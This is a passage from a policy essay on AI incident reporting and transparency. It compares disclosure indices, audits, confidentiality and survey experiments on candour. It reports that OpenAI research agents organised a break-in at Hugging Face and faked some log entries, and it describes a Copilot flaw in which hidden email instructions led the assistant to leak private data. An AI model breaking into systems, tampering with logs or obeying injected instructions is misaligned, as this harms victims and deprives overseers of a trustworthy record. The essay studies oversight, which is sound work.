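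The fall exaggerates how much less companies disclose, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several of the others stricter. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies that prepared their own report for the index fell from 14 to seven. One that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

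What companies leave out follows a pattern.

| What the company publishes | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Security measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to rerun the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts to rerun the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |
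| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 |

Wan and colleagues attribute much of this to companies' self-interest. High capability scores attract customers, while risk results could help someone sue the company. Terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, and every company publishes them. This is some evidence for the critics' warning about defensive drafting, since companies are most willing to publish what protects or promotes them.

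The case for confidentiality is weakest for usage, one of the three subjects that governments want reports on. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations and the economic tasks people use its model for, which shows that a developer can describe usage without naming users. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, said they lack some of this information because their customers run the models.

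IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM may have had less to lose. It estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a company that spends far more on a frontier model has more to hide from rivals.

In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. The highest overall grade was a C+, which Anthropic kept. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. On sharing information, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a B-, and no other company received more than a D+. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the disclosures of that summer and autumn.

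In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five large American developers it covered. By the following June, Anthropic had published one, citing its duties under California and EU law. OpenAI told the institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. This damaging admission, made under the company's own name, shows that companies sometimes answer public questionnaires frankly. But four of the nine companies did not return the survey, including xAI, which had answered every earlier one.

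The grades cannot show whether the companies are honest. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. A developer could therefore improve its grade with a detailed but false account of its safety tests, and the institute might not notice.

### Checking capability claims

When a developer releases a model, outsiders can repeat some of its tests. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model the following April and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model, and its own chart had included a lower score close to Epoch's. Both figures may well have been correct, but the one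 in the headlines described a system that customers could not use. (Epoch was not fully independent, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.)

In April 2025, Meta similarly advertised a second-place ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it.

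Outsiders caught both discrepancies within months, so publication worked as its advocates expect. But both companies had chosen figures that made a model look more capable. A developer asked about biological weapons or cyberattacks has an incentive to make its model look less capable, and outsiders find understatement harder to catch. A tester who gets a lower score than the developer claimed has reason to ask questions. To disprove a report that a model could not help with a weapon, however, a tester has to find a method that works, which may take specialist knowledge and a version of the model without its safeguards.

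Few outsiders get to check a developer's claims for themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers paid some of the outside testers, and it was unclear whether others were free to publish. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. When a model never leaves the company, the public cannot rerun the tests it reads about in a report.

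### Findings that would help an attacker

Some capability findings are dangerous to publish in full. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working attacks, some for less than $50 a run. People who use that software have a strong claim to know that such a model exists. But publishing each flaw before the software's makers could fix it would have put those users in more danger.

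The public's right to know about a risk can be met without publishing the details that would help someone cause harm. Withholding those details is a bigger problem for the claim about accuracy, because outsiders need them to check the results. Wan and colleagues count a test as reproducible only if the company publishes its code and prompts. Publishing these for a mathematics test carries little risk. But for a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, the prompts that succeeded could be the most dangerous part of the report, because an attacker could use them.

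Companies also have an incentive to call embarrassing information dangerous. Wan and colleagues think developers can describe how they protect a model from theft with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google both described their protections, although they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. A blanket security exemption would therefore hide more than necessary, even if companies have to withhold some details or delay them until a repair is ready.

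Someone must then decide which details to withhold and check the full version on the public's behalf. For the most dangerous capabilities, that will usually be a government agency. Advocates of disclosure would have to rely on the kind of institution that kept the stapler reports from the public, and the public could judge the agency's work only from what it chose to release.

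## The case for audits and penalties, with a model of the developer's choice

People who favour audits with penalties think the other camps worry too much about who reads a report. They expect a developer to report carefully to a statistician, a regulator or a journalist if it thinks someone will check its account, and they see little to stop it from misreporting to any of them otherwise. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers have the full records of their own systems but poor incentives to share some of what they find.

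A simple model of one decision shows what secrecy can add to the threat of being caught.

### The decision to report

Suppose a developer has discovered an incident that no outsider has yet traced to it. It can report the incident or stay silent. Six quantities affect the choice:

- *q* is the chance that the incident comes out anyway, through a victim, an employee or a researcher.
- *H* is the developer's loss if the incident becomes public.
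- *P* is the extra penalty if the incident comes out and the developer had concealed it.
- *L* is the legal cost that the report itself brings, such as an investigation that starts from it.
- *r* is the chance that the report becomes public. It is 1 for a published report and 0 for one that stays perfectly secret.
- *B* is any benefit from reporting, such as a lighter inspection regime.

If the developer stays silent, the incident comes out with probability *q*, and the developer then loses both *H* and *P*. The expected cost of silence is

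*q*(*H* + *P*)

If it reports, it pays *L* and gains *B* for certain. The incident may still come out anyway, with probability *q*. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − *q*, the report itself may become public, with probability *r*. The expected cost of reporting is

*L* − *B* + *qH* + *r*(1 − *q*)*H*

Both expressions contain *qH*, because the developer risks that loss whatever it does. Removing it from both sides shows that the developer reports if

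*L* + *r*(1 − *q*)*H* < *qP* + *B*

These policies change different parts of this condition. Secrecy lowers *r*. Use restrictions, legal privilege and safe harbours mostly lower *L*. Audits raise *q*, and fines for concealment raise *P*.

The table shows five cases with *H* = 100, *P* = 50 and *B* = 0. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Case | *L* | *q* | *L* + *r*(1 − *q*)*H* | *qP* | Does the developer report? |
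|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | 20 | 0.3 | 90 | 15 | No |
| Fully confidential report | 20 | 0.3 | 20 | 15 | No |
| Confidential, with a lower legal cost | 5 | 0.3 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Confidential, with likelier discovery | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| Public report, with discovery almost certain | 20 | 0.9 | 30 | 45 | Yes |

At *q* = 0.3, complete secrecy cuts the added cost of a report from 90 to 20, but the developer still stays silent because silence risks only 15. With *L* at 20, a confidential report is better than silence once *q* passes 0.4, and a public report is better once *q* passes 0.8, so secrecy changes the decision only between those values. Secrecy rarely suffices alone because it removes the most cost when discovery is unlikely, which is also when the developer has little reason to report.

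The developer also has to trust the promise of confidentiality. In the third case, a lower legal cost makes a confidential report worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance of the report becoming public is below about 14%.

Secrecy can also stand in for very large fines. At *q* = 0.3 and *L* = 20, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 300 to make a public report pay, but only 67 for a confidential one. In California, an amendment to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. If the fine were the whole of *P*, a developer with a 30% chance of being caught would expect to pay at most $300,000 for silence, and defending one large lawsuit could cost more than that. (Customers and juries may punish a cover-up too, so *P* is probably larger than the fine.)

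### A discount for confessing

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives a formal basis for the idea that people will confess if silence is expensive enough. In its model, an authority examines some people at random and fines those who have done harm. If it examines 30% of them and the fine is 50, someone who has done harm and keeps quiet faces an expected fine of 15. The authority then offers anyone who confesses a guaranteed fine of 15, or slightly less.

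The guilty accept, because they expect to pay no more by confessing than by staying silent. Harmful acts become no more attractive, because the expected fine is unchanged. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine the people who confessed. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any enforcement scheme without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that deters just as much harm and costs less to enforce. In their model, people confess if the cost of reporting is no more than the chance of being caught times the penalty. The developer's condition has the same form when *r* and *B* are zero.

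If the authority waived the whole penalty for everyone who confessed, people could cause harm without being punished, and they would do it more often. A safe harbour for AI developers that waived all penalties for serious incidents would have the same problem.

Their more general result shows whom to audit when harms differ in size. Suppose the maximum fine is 100, and the authority charges 30 for confessing to the worst act, 10 for a minor one and nothing for reporting that nothing happened. By their formula, it should examine 30% of the people who report nothing, about 22% of those who admit the minor act and none of those who admit the worst. Someone who did the worst act then expects to pay 30 whatever they report, so they gain nothing by lying. For AI, this suggests that auditors should examine developers that report no incidents more often than those that report some.

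A safety agency couldn't follow the formula completely, because it would also want to investigate the worst confessed incidents and learn from them. The authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model only wants to deter harm at the lowest cost. It also controls all the consequences of confessing, whereas no regulator can reduce a developer's penalty from bad publicity. The best reason for someone who believes in audits to accept some secrecy is that it limits this publicity, which brings the consequences of reporting closer to the penalty the regulator chose.

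Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why people don't always confess in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small, or people may underestimate the penalty or their chance of being caught. Some don't know that they have broken a rule. Others know from their circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught, and a developer that controls its own logs will often be in that position.

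### Why bank ratings are secret

American bank supervisors examine most banks every year and rate them from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as capital, management and earnings. Supervisors keep the ratings secret, and banks may not reveal them. In *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, Prescott (2008) argues that publishing this information would make it more expensive for supervisors to collect.

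Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain why publishing supervisory results could make banks less candid. Supervisors can't see everything inside a bank, so they depend partly on what it tells them. If they published the results, a bank that admitted a problem would have to deal with investors as well as the supervisor. A healthy bank wouldn't mind, but a weak one would be reluctant to share what it knew, so supervisors would learn least from the banks they most needed to understand. In the developer's condition, publication adds the loss *r*(1 − *q*)*H*.

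Letting each bank decide whether to publish its own rating would not solve the problem. The strongest banks would publish, investors would suspect the rest, and the best of those would then publish too, until only the weakest stayed silent. Supervisors who want secrecy must therefore impose it on every bank. The same could happen if AI developers were free to publish favourable reports they had given to a regulator, since customers would start to treat silence as a bad sign. But forbidding developers to publish their own safety results would be a serious drawback, even if it made their reports more candid. The argument also depends on banks being unable to fake their ratings, whereas a developer could publish only the flattering parts of its report.

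Prescott and Slivinski make an exception for the "stress test" that 19 large banks underwent in 2009. The government wanted to reassure investors, and it could do that only by publishing the results. A government that tested an AI model to reassure the public would have the same reason to publish.

The financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt disagree with Prescott about routine ratings. In *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), they reply that Prescott's analysis leaves out what investors do with the information, such as pressing a weak bank to change before it fails. They also note that banks have reason to mislead supervisors even when ratings are secret, so the law needs penalties either way. They propose publishing the ratings and raising the penalties for untruthful or incomplete reports. In the illustration above, *P* would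 have to rise from 67 to 300, which works only if courts will impose penalties that large.

Mehran and Spatt are more persuasive about the supervisors themselves. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors struggled with its problems for more than 18 months, but the public learned of its condition only when it collapsed in 2023. Examiners also told Mehran and Spatt that fear of being wrong can delay a downgrade for several quarters. Yet they concede that publishing the supervisors' assessments probably would not have saved the bank, because the assessments were inadequate. Prescott worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, which supervises banks, so he had an institutional interest in the question. His argument is also a theory about how banks would behave, and it needs to be tested against what they actually do.

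### What the model leaves out

A real report contains many facts, and a developer can decide separately whether to include each one. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, but only OpenAI's records could show how its agents had organised it. A developer in that position could describe the break-in accurately, omit the rest, and still receive any benefit the law offered for reporting. Safe harbours should therefore cover only the facts a developer discloses. Specific questions on the form would also help, because a number is easier to prove false than a vague paragraph.

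The model also applies only to a developer that already knows about the incident. A developer that never looks for incidents still faces the expected loss *qH* but pays neither *L* nor *P*. With the numbers above and *q* = 0.3, ignorance costs 30, a confidential report with the lower legal cost costs 35, and concealing a known incident costs 45. A higher penalty for concealment raises the last of these costs but doesn't change the cost of ignorance. Developers have some reason to look, since an undiscovered fault may cause a worse incident later, but the law would still need to penalise a failure to monitor.

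Developers will also deal with the same regulator for years. If a regulator catches one false report, it can check the next ten more closely, so a developer may lose much more than *P* by its first lie. The regulator can also reward a good record with fewer inspections. But a series of honest reports could help a prosecutor show a pattern of negligence, and a regulator that relies on a developer's cooperation may become reluctant to criticise it.

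Finally, managers may gain from hiding an incident even when the company loses. They may protect their chance of promotion and leave before anyone finds out, while shareholders pay the fine. Angelucci and Han, who study how to divide penalties between companies and their staff, note that schemes in which companies report their own misconduct often shield the employees involved as well. Schemes in which employees report their own misconduct are rare, and have no systematic way of deciding what the company should then pay.

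Employees can also raise *q* a lot. Suppose seven people know about an incident, and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If 20 people know, it is about 64%, which is enough in the illustration to make a confidential report worthwhile even at the higher legal cost. These figures are rough because people in one office influence each other, and a company can lower the chances by frightening its staff.

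### What an auditor would need

An auditor can check an incident report only if the evidence still exists. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the instructions an agent received, the outside material it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the results its tools returned. They also want records of changes to the model and the surrounding software. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds the identity the agent used for each tool call, which helps investigators tell whether someone had given the agent too much access or the agent had bypassed the controls.

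Public notices about a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant left out information an engineer would need to judge whether the repair was adequate. Researchers had found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The notices described what had happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

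Developers often delete such records quickly. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. These limits protect users' privacy, but a 30-day limit on OpenAI's internal logs would have erased the record of the June Medicare breach before OpenAI's security team documented it in August. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a set period, extending that period when an investigation starts, and storing records for longer when agents do riskier work.

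Logs also have to be kept where agents can't alter them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents in the Hugging Face attack faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. METR found only small-scale faking. It also looked for subtler tampering and found none, though successful tampering might leave no trace.

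SB 53 doesn't specify which agent logs a developer must keep. GovAI wants rules on preserving data and more reliable ways to identify whose agent caused an incident. Better identification would make concealment riskier when there is a victim. A draft of the EU's code of practice asked developers for the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", so a developer that had deleted its logs would have much less to report.

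#### Access to the model

To check a capability report, an auditor needs the version of the model that the developer tested, along with its settings, the prompts and the number of attempts. The auditor may also need the safeguards removed. Even when METR was only using a model to analyse transcripts, OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered until the company switched them off, a step METR called crucial to its work. METR could not question the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

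In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes giving a US government agency the power to examine a model and its documents after an incident. Before release, the developer would write a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. This turns a capability report into something that later events can contradict, and it covers near misses. But a developer could write vague claims that few events would weaken. The proposal is also limited to publicly released systems, so it would have missed an incident involving a research model that never left the company.

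European law already provides some of this access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to it, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. California has no similar power under SB 53, though its attorney general can issue subpoenas after opening an investigation.

#### Investigators who can disagree with the developer

METR's investigation is the best recent example of what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The additional transcripts helped METR understand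 much more, and it substantially revised its account.

OpenAI invited the investigators back, answered their questions and shared more data when they asked. It also set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR wrote that, except where it said so, the removals had not affected its conclusions. The agreement covered seven questions, which did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how far the agents had compromised its systems. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR still had to rely heavily on it to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that its analysis contained lies.

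METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again had influenced judgment calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the disclosure. But an investigator who depends on invitations has a reason to soften criticism, and a government investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to do so.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' work. Neither California nor the EU currently requires independent investigations. The FRONTIER Act would not give officials subpoena power, but it would require yearly independent audits of large developers.

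An investigative body also needs a secure legal basis. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major hacks. It had no subpoena power and no statute of its own, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating a breach of American telecoms companies.

#### Employees who can speak

Employees may know about problems that an auditor might never notice, such as a missing log or a test that was too easy. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns more than it protects auditors' access. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains that employers must let employees raise concerns anonymously, update the employee every month and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, except any whom the report implicates. This should make it harder for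 one manager to suppress a warning, but reports still go through the company.

The California Assembly's list of amendments also includes removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. A contractor who tests models or monitors agents for misbehavior may see the same evidence as an employee but has less protection if they report it.

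## Experiments on confidentiality promises, candour and unanswered questions

The case for confidentiality assumes that people tell more of the truth when it is less likely to hurt them. Survey researchers have tested this since the 1970s by randomly promising confidentiality to some people and not others, then comparing their answers. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, pooled earlier experiments and found no general gain in response from a stronger promise. When the questions were sensitive, there was a statistically significant but small gain.

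AI incident reports are sensitive, which gives some support to the case for confidentiality. But "response" can mean agreeing to take part or answering every question, and a promise of confidentiality may improve one without the other. Neither measure shows whether the answers are true.

### Unanswered questions

Singer (1978), in *Informed Consent*, drew a national sample of 2,084 Americans for interviews about drinking, marijuana, sex and mental health, as well as leisure. Interviewers promised some people absolute confidentiality and gave others a weaker promise or none. The promise did not significantly change how many people agreed to an interview, but it did reduce how often they left questions unanswered.

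The reduction was modest because most people answered nearly every question whatever the interviewer promised. Singer looked at the questions that more than 3% of people had skipped, all of which were about behaviour. People promised absolute confidentiality skipped these less often, but the difference was statistically significant for only some of the questions.

Asking for a signature had a clearer effect. About 71% of people gave an interview when they were not asked to sign a consent form, compared with 64% or 65% of those who were asked. Signing the form, which was meant to protect them, also put their names on a document.

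It is less clear whether the promise made people more truthful. *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* (Hippler, Schwarz and Singer, 1990), a German paper on data-protection promises, notes that people given the absolute promise reported more of the sensitive behaviour. Researchers often take that as a sign of honesty, but Singer's own 1978 summary described no large or consistent effect on answer quality.

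A confidentiality promise can also reduce responses if it comes at the wrong moment. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes a 1986 telephone experiment by Frey in which some people were reminded during the survey that their answers were confidential. They left more questions unanswered than those who got no reminder, though the difference was significant only for questions about income.

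### When a promise alarms people

To explain results like Frey's, Hippler and colleagues proposed that people assume a researcher has a reason for whatever he tells them, so if he talks at length about confidentiality, they suspect that his questions will be unpleasant.

They tested this in West Germany, where protests and a court ruling had delayed the national census and made data protection a public issue. In June 1988 they wrote to 198 randomly chosen residents of Viernheim, a town in Hesse, inviting them to take part in a survey called "Citizen 1988". Half the letters contained a detailed promise of confidentiality and a leaflet on data protection. Among the people they could reach, 22.2% of those sent the leaflet agreed to take part, compared with 41.9% of those who were not sent it.

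A smaller experiment with 48 students at the University of Mannheim suggested why. Students who got the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions. They also thought their data was more likely to fall into the wrong hands, the fear the leaflet was meant to calm. A one-sentence promise of anonymity did not have this effect.

The leaflet made people less likely to agree, but it may not have reduced the number of completed questionnaires. When the researchers sent the questionnaire to the Viernheim residents who had agreed, 12 of the 14 who had seen the leaflet returned it, compared with 16 of the 26 who had not. Overall, 12 of the 63 people in the leaflet group and 16 of the 62 in the other group completed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small experiment. In a 1992 English-language paper, the same three researchers advised against detailed assurances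 in surveys on harmless subjects.

Later work suggests that this alarm doesn't occur reliably. Van der Haer and Meidert (2014), in *Undisclosed privacy*, invited 2,623 new students at the University of Konstanz to a web survey about their studies. Some got the full privacy terms in the invitation, some saw them in bold type, and some had to tick a box to accept them. None of these changes had a significant effect by itself in the main analysis. Students who got both the long invitation and the tick-box were more likely to quit partway, which the researchers attributed to the extra effort.

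### The wording of the promise and the force of law

In the largest experiment on wording, Dillman, Singer and colleagues (1996) sent questionnaires with the content of the 1990 US census short form to a national sample of 30,000 households. They compared two prominently displayed promises of confidentiality and tested a notice that the law required a reply. The choice of promise made no significant difference. The notice raised returns significantly, even when it appeared only on the envelope. In interviews afterwards, people did not seem to resent the notice.

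This is good evidence that a legal duty gets households to return forms, but weaker evidence that confidentiality promises don't work, because the researchers compared one promise with another and the short form asks for little that most households want to hide. They also counted returned forms without checking whether the answers were true.

*The Impact of Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns on Survey Participation* (Singer, Mathiowetz and Couper, 1993) found that people who worried about confidentiality were less likely to mail back the 1990 census, but the effect was not very large. This gives little reason to think that fear of disclosure keeps many households from replying.

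The US government later had to test a confidentiality promise that had actually become weaker. A 2015 law required federal agencies to let the Department of Homeland Security screen their networks for cyberattacks, so statistical agencies could no longer promise that only their own staff and sworn agents would see people's answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics added a sentence to its pledge, telling respondents that federal systems are protected "through cybersecurity screening of transmitted data". In *Civil Rights Coalition Comments on Changes to Census Bureau's Confidentiality Pledge*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that access by unsworn officials could frighten disadvantaged communities and make census data less valid.

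The Bureau of Labor Statistics tested its old and new confidentiality pledges on 1,067 online workers. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2017) reports no difference in how many finished the survey or how many questions they skipped. A separate Census Bureau test, which tracked the eye movements of some of its 30 volunteers, suggested that this was because people paid little attention to the new wording. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses the extra sentence in the new pledge.

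Kaplan was cautious about this result because more than 98% of the online workers answered every question, the questions were mostly neutral, and the workers were anonymous and paid to take part. The test could easily have missed an effect on people with secrets to protect. The result still suggests that a government can weaken a guarantee without most respondents noticing, so a steady response rate may not show that they trust it.

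### The chance of exposure and the harm it could do

Couper, Singer and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, went further and told people that the promise might fail. In June 2008 they posted questionnaires to 8,000 Americans, with $2 in each envelope. Every letter promised confidentiality. Some letters added that there was a one in ten chance, or a one in a million chance, that someone would connect the recipient's name with the answers. Some also listed what might happen then, such as a partner discovering an affair. (The letters were part of an experiment, and the researchers later wrote to explain this and to assure people that their answers were confidential.)

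| Warning in the letter | Share of questionnaires returned |
|---|---|
| One in ten chance of exposure, with possible harms | 24.0% |
| One in ten chance of exposure, no harms listed | 31.9% |
| One in a million chance, with possible harms | 28.7% |
| One in a million chance, no harms listed | 29.9% |
| No warning | 28.6% |

The stated chance of exposure had no significant effect on the return rate. Listing the harms significantly reduced it, from about 31% to 26% among people who had received a warning. The subject of the questionnaire had a much larger effect. About 41% of people returned a questionnaire on leisure, compared with 22% for one on sex and 18% for one on money. Among those who replied, neither the stated risk nor the list of harms changed how many questions they left blank.

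Although the previous section's model of a developer's decision multiplied the chance that a report becomes public by the loss if it does, these people reacted to the loss and mostly ignored the chance. Only 28% of those who received a questionnaire returned it, so the result may not hold for surveys with higher response rates. But Couper and colleagues found something similar in a web experiment with 4,603 volunteers, who rated their willingness to join imaginary surveys. A sensitive topic lowered willingness by about three points on an 11-point scale, while a one in ten risk of exposure, presented with a description of the harm, lowered it by less than one.

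### Anonymity compared with confidentiality

Anonymity also protects people from whoever receives their answers, which can make a very large difference to someone with something to admit.

Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates. The researchers had independent information about whether 79 of the students had cheated. Among those who had, 25% admitted it when the researchers promised confidentiality and 74% when the questionnaire was anonymous. The researchers also told some students that such behaviour was common and others that it was rare, but this had no effect.

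Ong and Weiss's experiment deserves a good deal of weight because few experiments on secrecy can check answers against the truth. Three-quarters of the cheats who were promised confidentiality did not admit to cheating. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2000) found a similar rate among people who had committed benefit fraud, 75% of whom denied it in face-to-face interviews. Still, Ong and Weiss had only a few dozen cheats at most in each group, and the gap they found between anonymity and confidentiality is probably larger than is typical. A 1993 review by Singer, which Mayer summarises, found that anonymity usually has only a modest advantage over confidentiality.

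Lelkes and colleagues (2012), in *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In three experiments, complete anonymity sometimes led college students to report more embarrassing things about themselves, but it consistently made their answers less accurate, and they put less thought into them.

Both findings can be true because people give wrong answers for different reasons. A student knows whether he cheated and can admit it with one tick, so the main obstacle is fear or shame, and anonymity removes much of it. Other questions take effort, such as working out how often something happened, and anonymous respondents have less reason to make that effort because they will never have to explain their answers.

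An incident report needs both honesty and care. A developer has to admit that its agent broke into someone's server, then spend days in the logs working out when the agent got in and what it took. If the regulator knows who filed the report, it can ask the developer about details such as two dates that don't match. NASA's aviation safety reporting system gets some of the benefits of both anonymous and identified reporting, because its analysts can question a pilot before they delete her name.

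### Random noise in a garment factory

Another way to protect people who report is to make each report deniable. Since 1965, researchers have done this by telling people to roll a die in private and say "yes" if it lands on certain numbers, whatever the truth. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person who gave it. But people with the most to fear often ignore the die and say "no".

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, had the computer add the noise instead. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers asked whether the worker's supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers answered in the ordinary way. For others, the system recorded every "yes" as a "yes" but turned about one in five "no" answers into a "yes", and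 the interviewer explained this in advance. If a supervisor got hold of the records, a worker with a recorded "yes" could say that the computer had changed their answer.

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it in the ordinary survey | Increase when the computer added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

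Reports of physical and sexual harassment almost quadrupled. The researchers had already removed the computer's false complaints from these figures, which is possible because they knew how much noise they had added. Let *s* be the share of workers who really answer "yes". The share that the computer records as "yes" is then

*y* = *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)

and rearranging gives

*s* = (*y* − 0.2) / 0.8

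For example, if the computer records 26% of workers as complaining, the true share is 7.5%. About 71% of the recorded complaints are noise, so nobody can tell from the records whether a particular worker complained.

The same study tested two gentler methods. Some interviewers did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor, which would make a leaked answer harder to trace. Others first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies to build trust. Neither method had a clear effect, though not asking about the team or supervisor may have slightly increased reports of physical harassment. Deniability worked much better than either, although workers still had to trust that the computer added the noise.

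The noise also protects workers who make false complaints out of a grudge, and the researchers had no independent record of supervisors' behaviour to check the reports against. Interviewers also told workers in the noise group that it was safe to report, so this reassurance, rather than the noise itself, might have changed their answers. To check, the researchers asked every worker a further question without any noise. The noise group did not answer it differently, which suggests that the workers had understood the protection and were responding to it.

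Deniability prevents the company from disciplining a supervisor over one recorded complaint, but the company can still learn how widespread threats are. The researchers estimated that supervisors had threatened at least one worker in 72% of teams, so firing a few bad supervisors would not have solved the problem.

A regulator could not use this method for incident reports, because a false report of a break-in at a named developer would do more harm than good. But it could use the method to survey a developer's staff, for instance by asking whether a manager had discouraged them from recording a safety problem. Suppose 200 people answered and ten of them, or 5%, said yes. If the computer decided separately for each answer whether to change it, the typical error in the estimate would be about 3.4 percentage points, by the formula in Boudreau and colleagues. If it instead picked exactly 40 of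 the 200 people in advance and recorded all of them as "yes", the typical error would fall to about 0.8 points. The second method protects people slightly less, because someone who learned who the 40 were could work out which of the others had said yes.

### Judgements and dissent

People who report harassment or cheating already know the facts, but much of a capability report is judgement, such as whether a model would give real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Secrecy can affect how frankly people give an opinion even when they have nothing to confess.

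Since the mid-1970s, American students have had a legal right to read their letters of reference unless they waive it. Ceci and Peters (1984), in *Letters of Reference*, found that referees wrote less favourable letters when the student could not read them. That fits the idea that people soften their criticism when its subject will see it. The harsher letters weren't necessarily more accurate, though, because a referee may be careless or unfair to someone who can't reply.

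A closer comparison involves a group of experts at the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 many members of the committee that sets interest rates learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the interest rates that Chairman Alan Greenspan proposed. Greenspan's growing reputation in those years could have had the same effect.

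Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing newer members with experienced ones. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation to build, whereas a change in Greenspan's standing might affect everyone. The researchers found that publication made newer members conform more but also prepare better. By their measure of how much each member influenced the debate, the better preparation mattered more than the conformity.

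Members of a developer's risk team might likewise check their figures more carefully and keep their doubts out of the written record if they expected outsiders to read their assessment. A five-year publication delay did not prevent this behaviour at the Fed, so promising to publish assessments late might not make the team much franker. A regulator that wants to know about disagreement within the team could ask each member for a separate confidential opinion.

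### From a respondent to a legal department

None of these experiments tested a promise made to a company. Kaplan warns that her data cannot show how businesses would react to the revised pledge, and there are good reasons to expect them to react differently.

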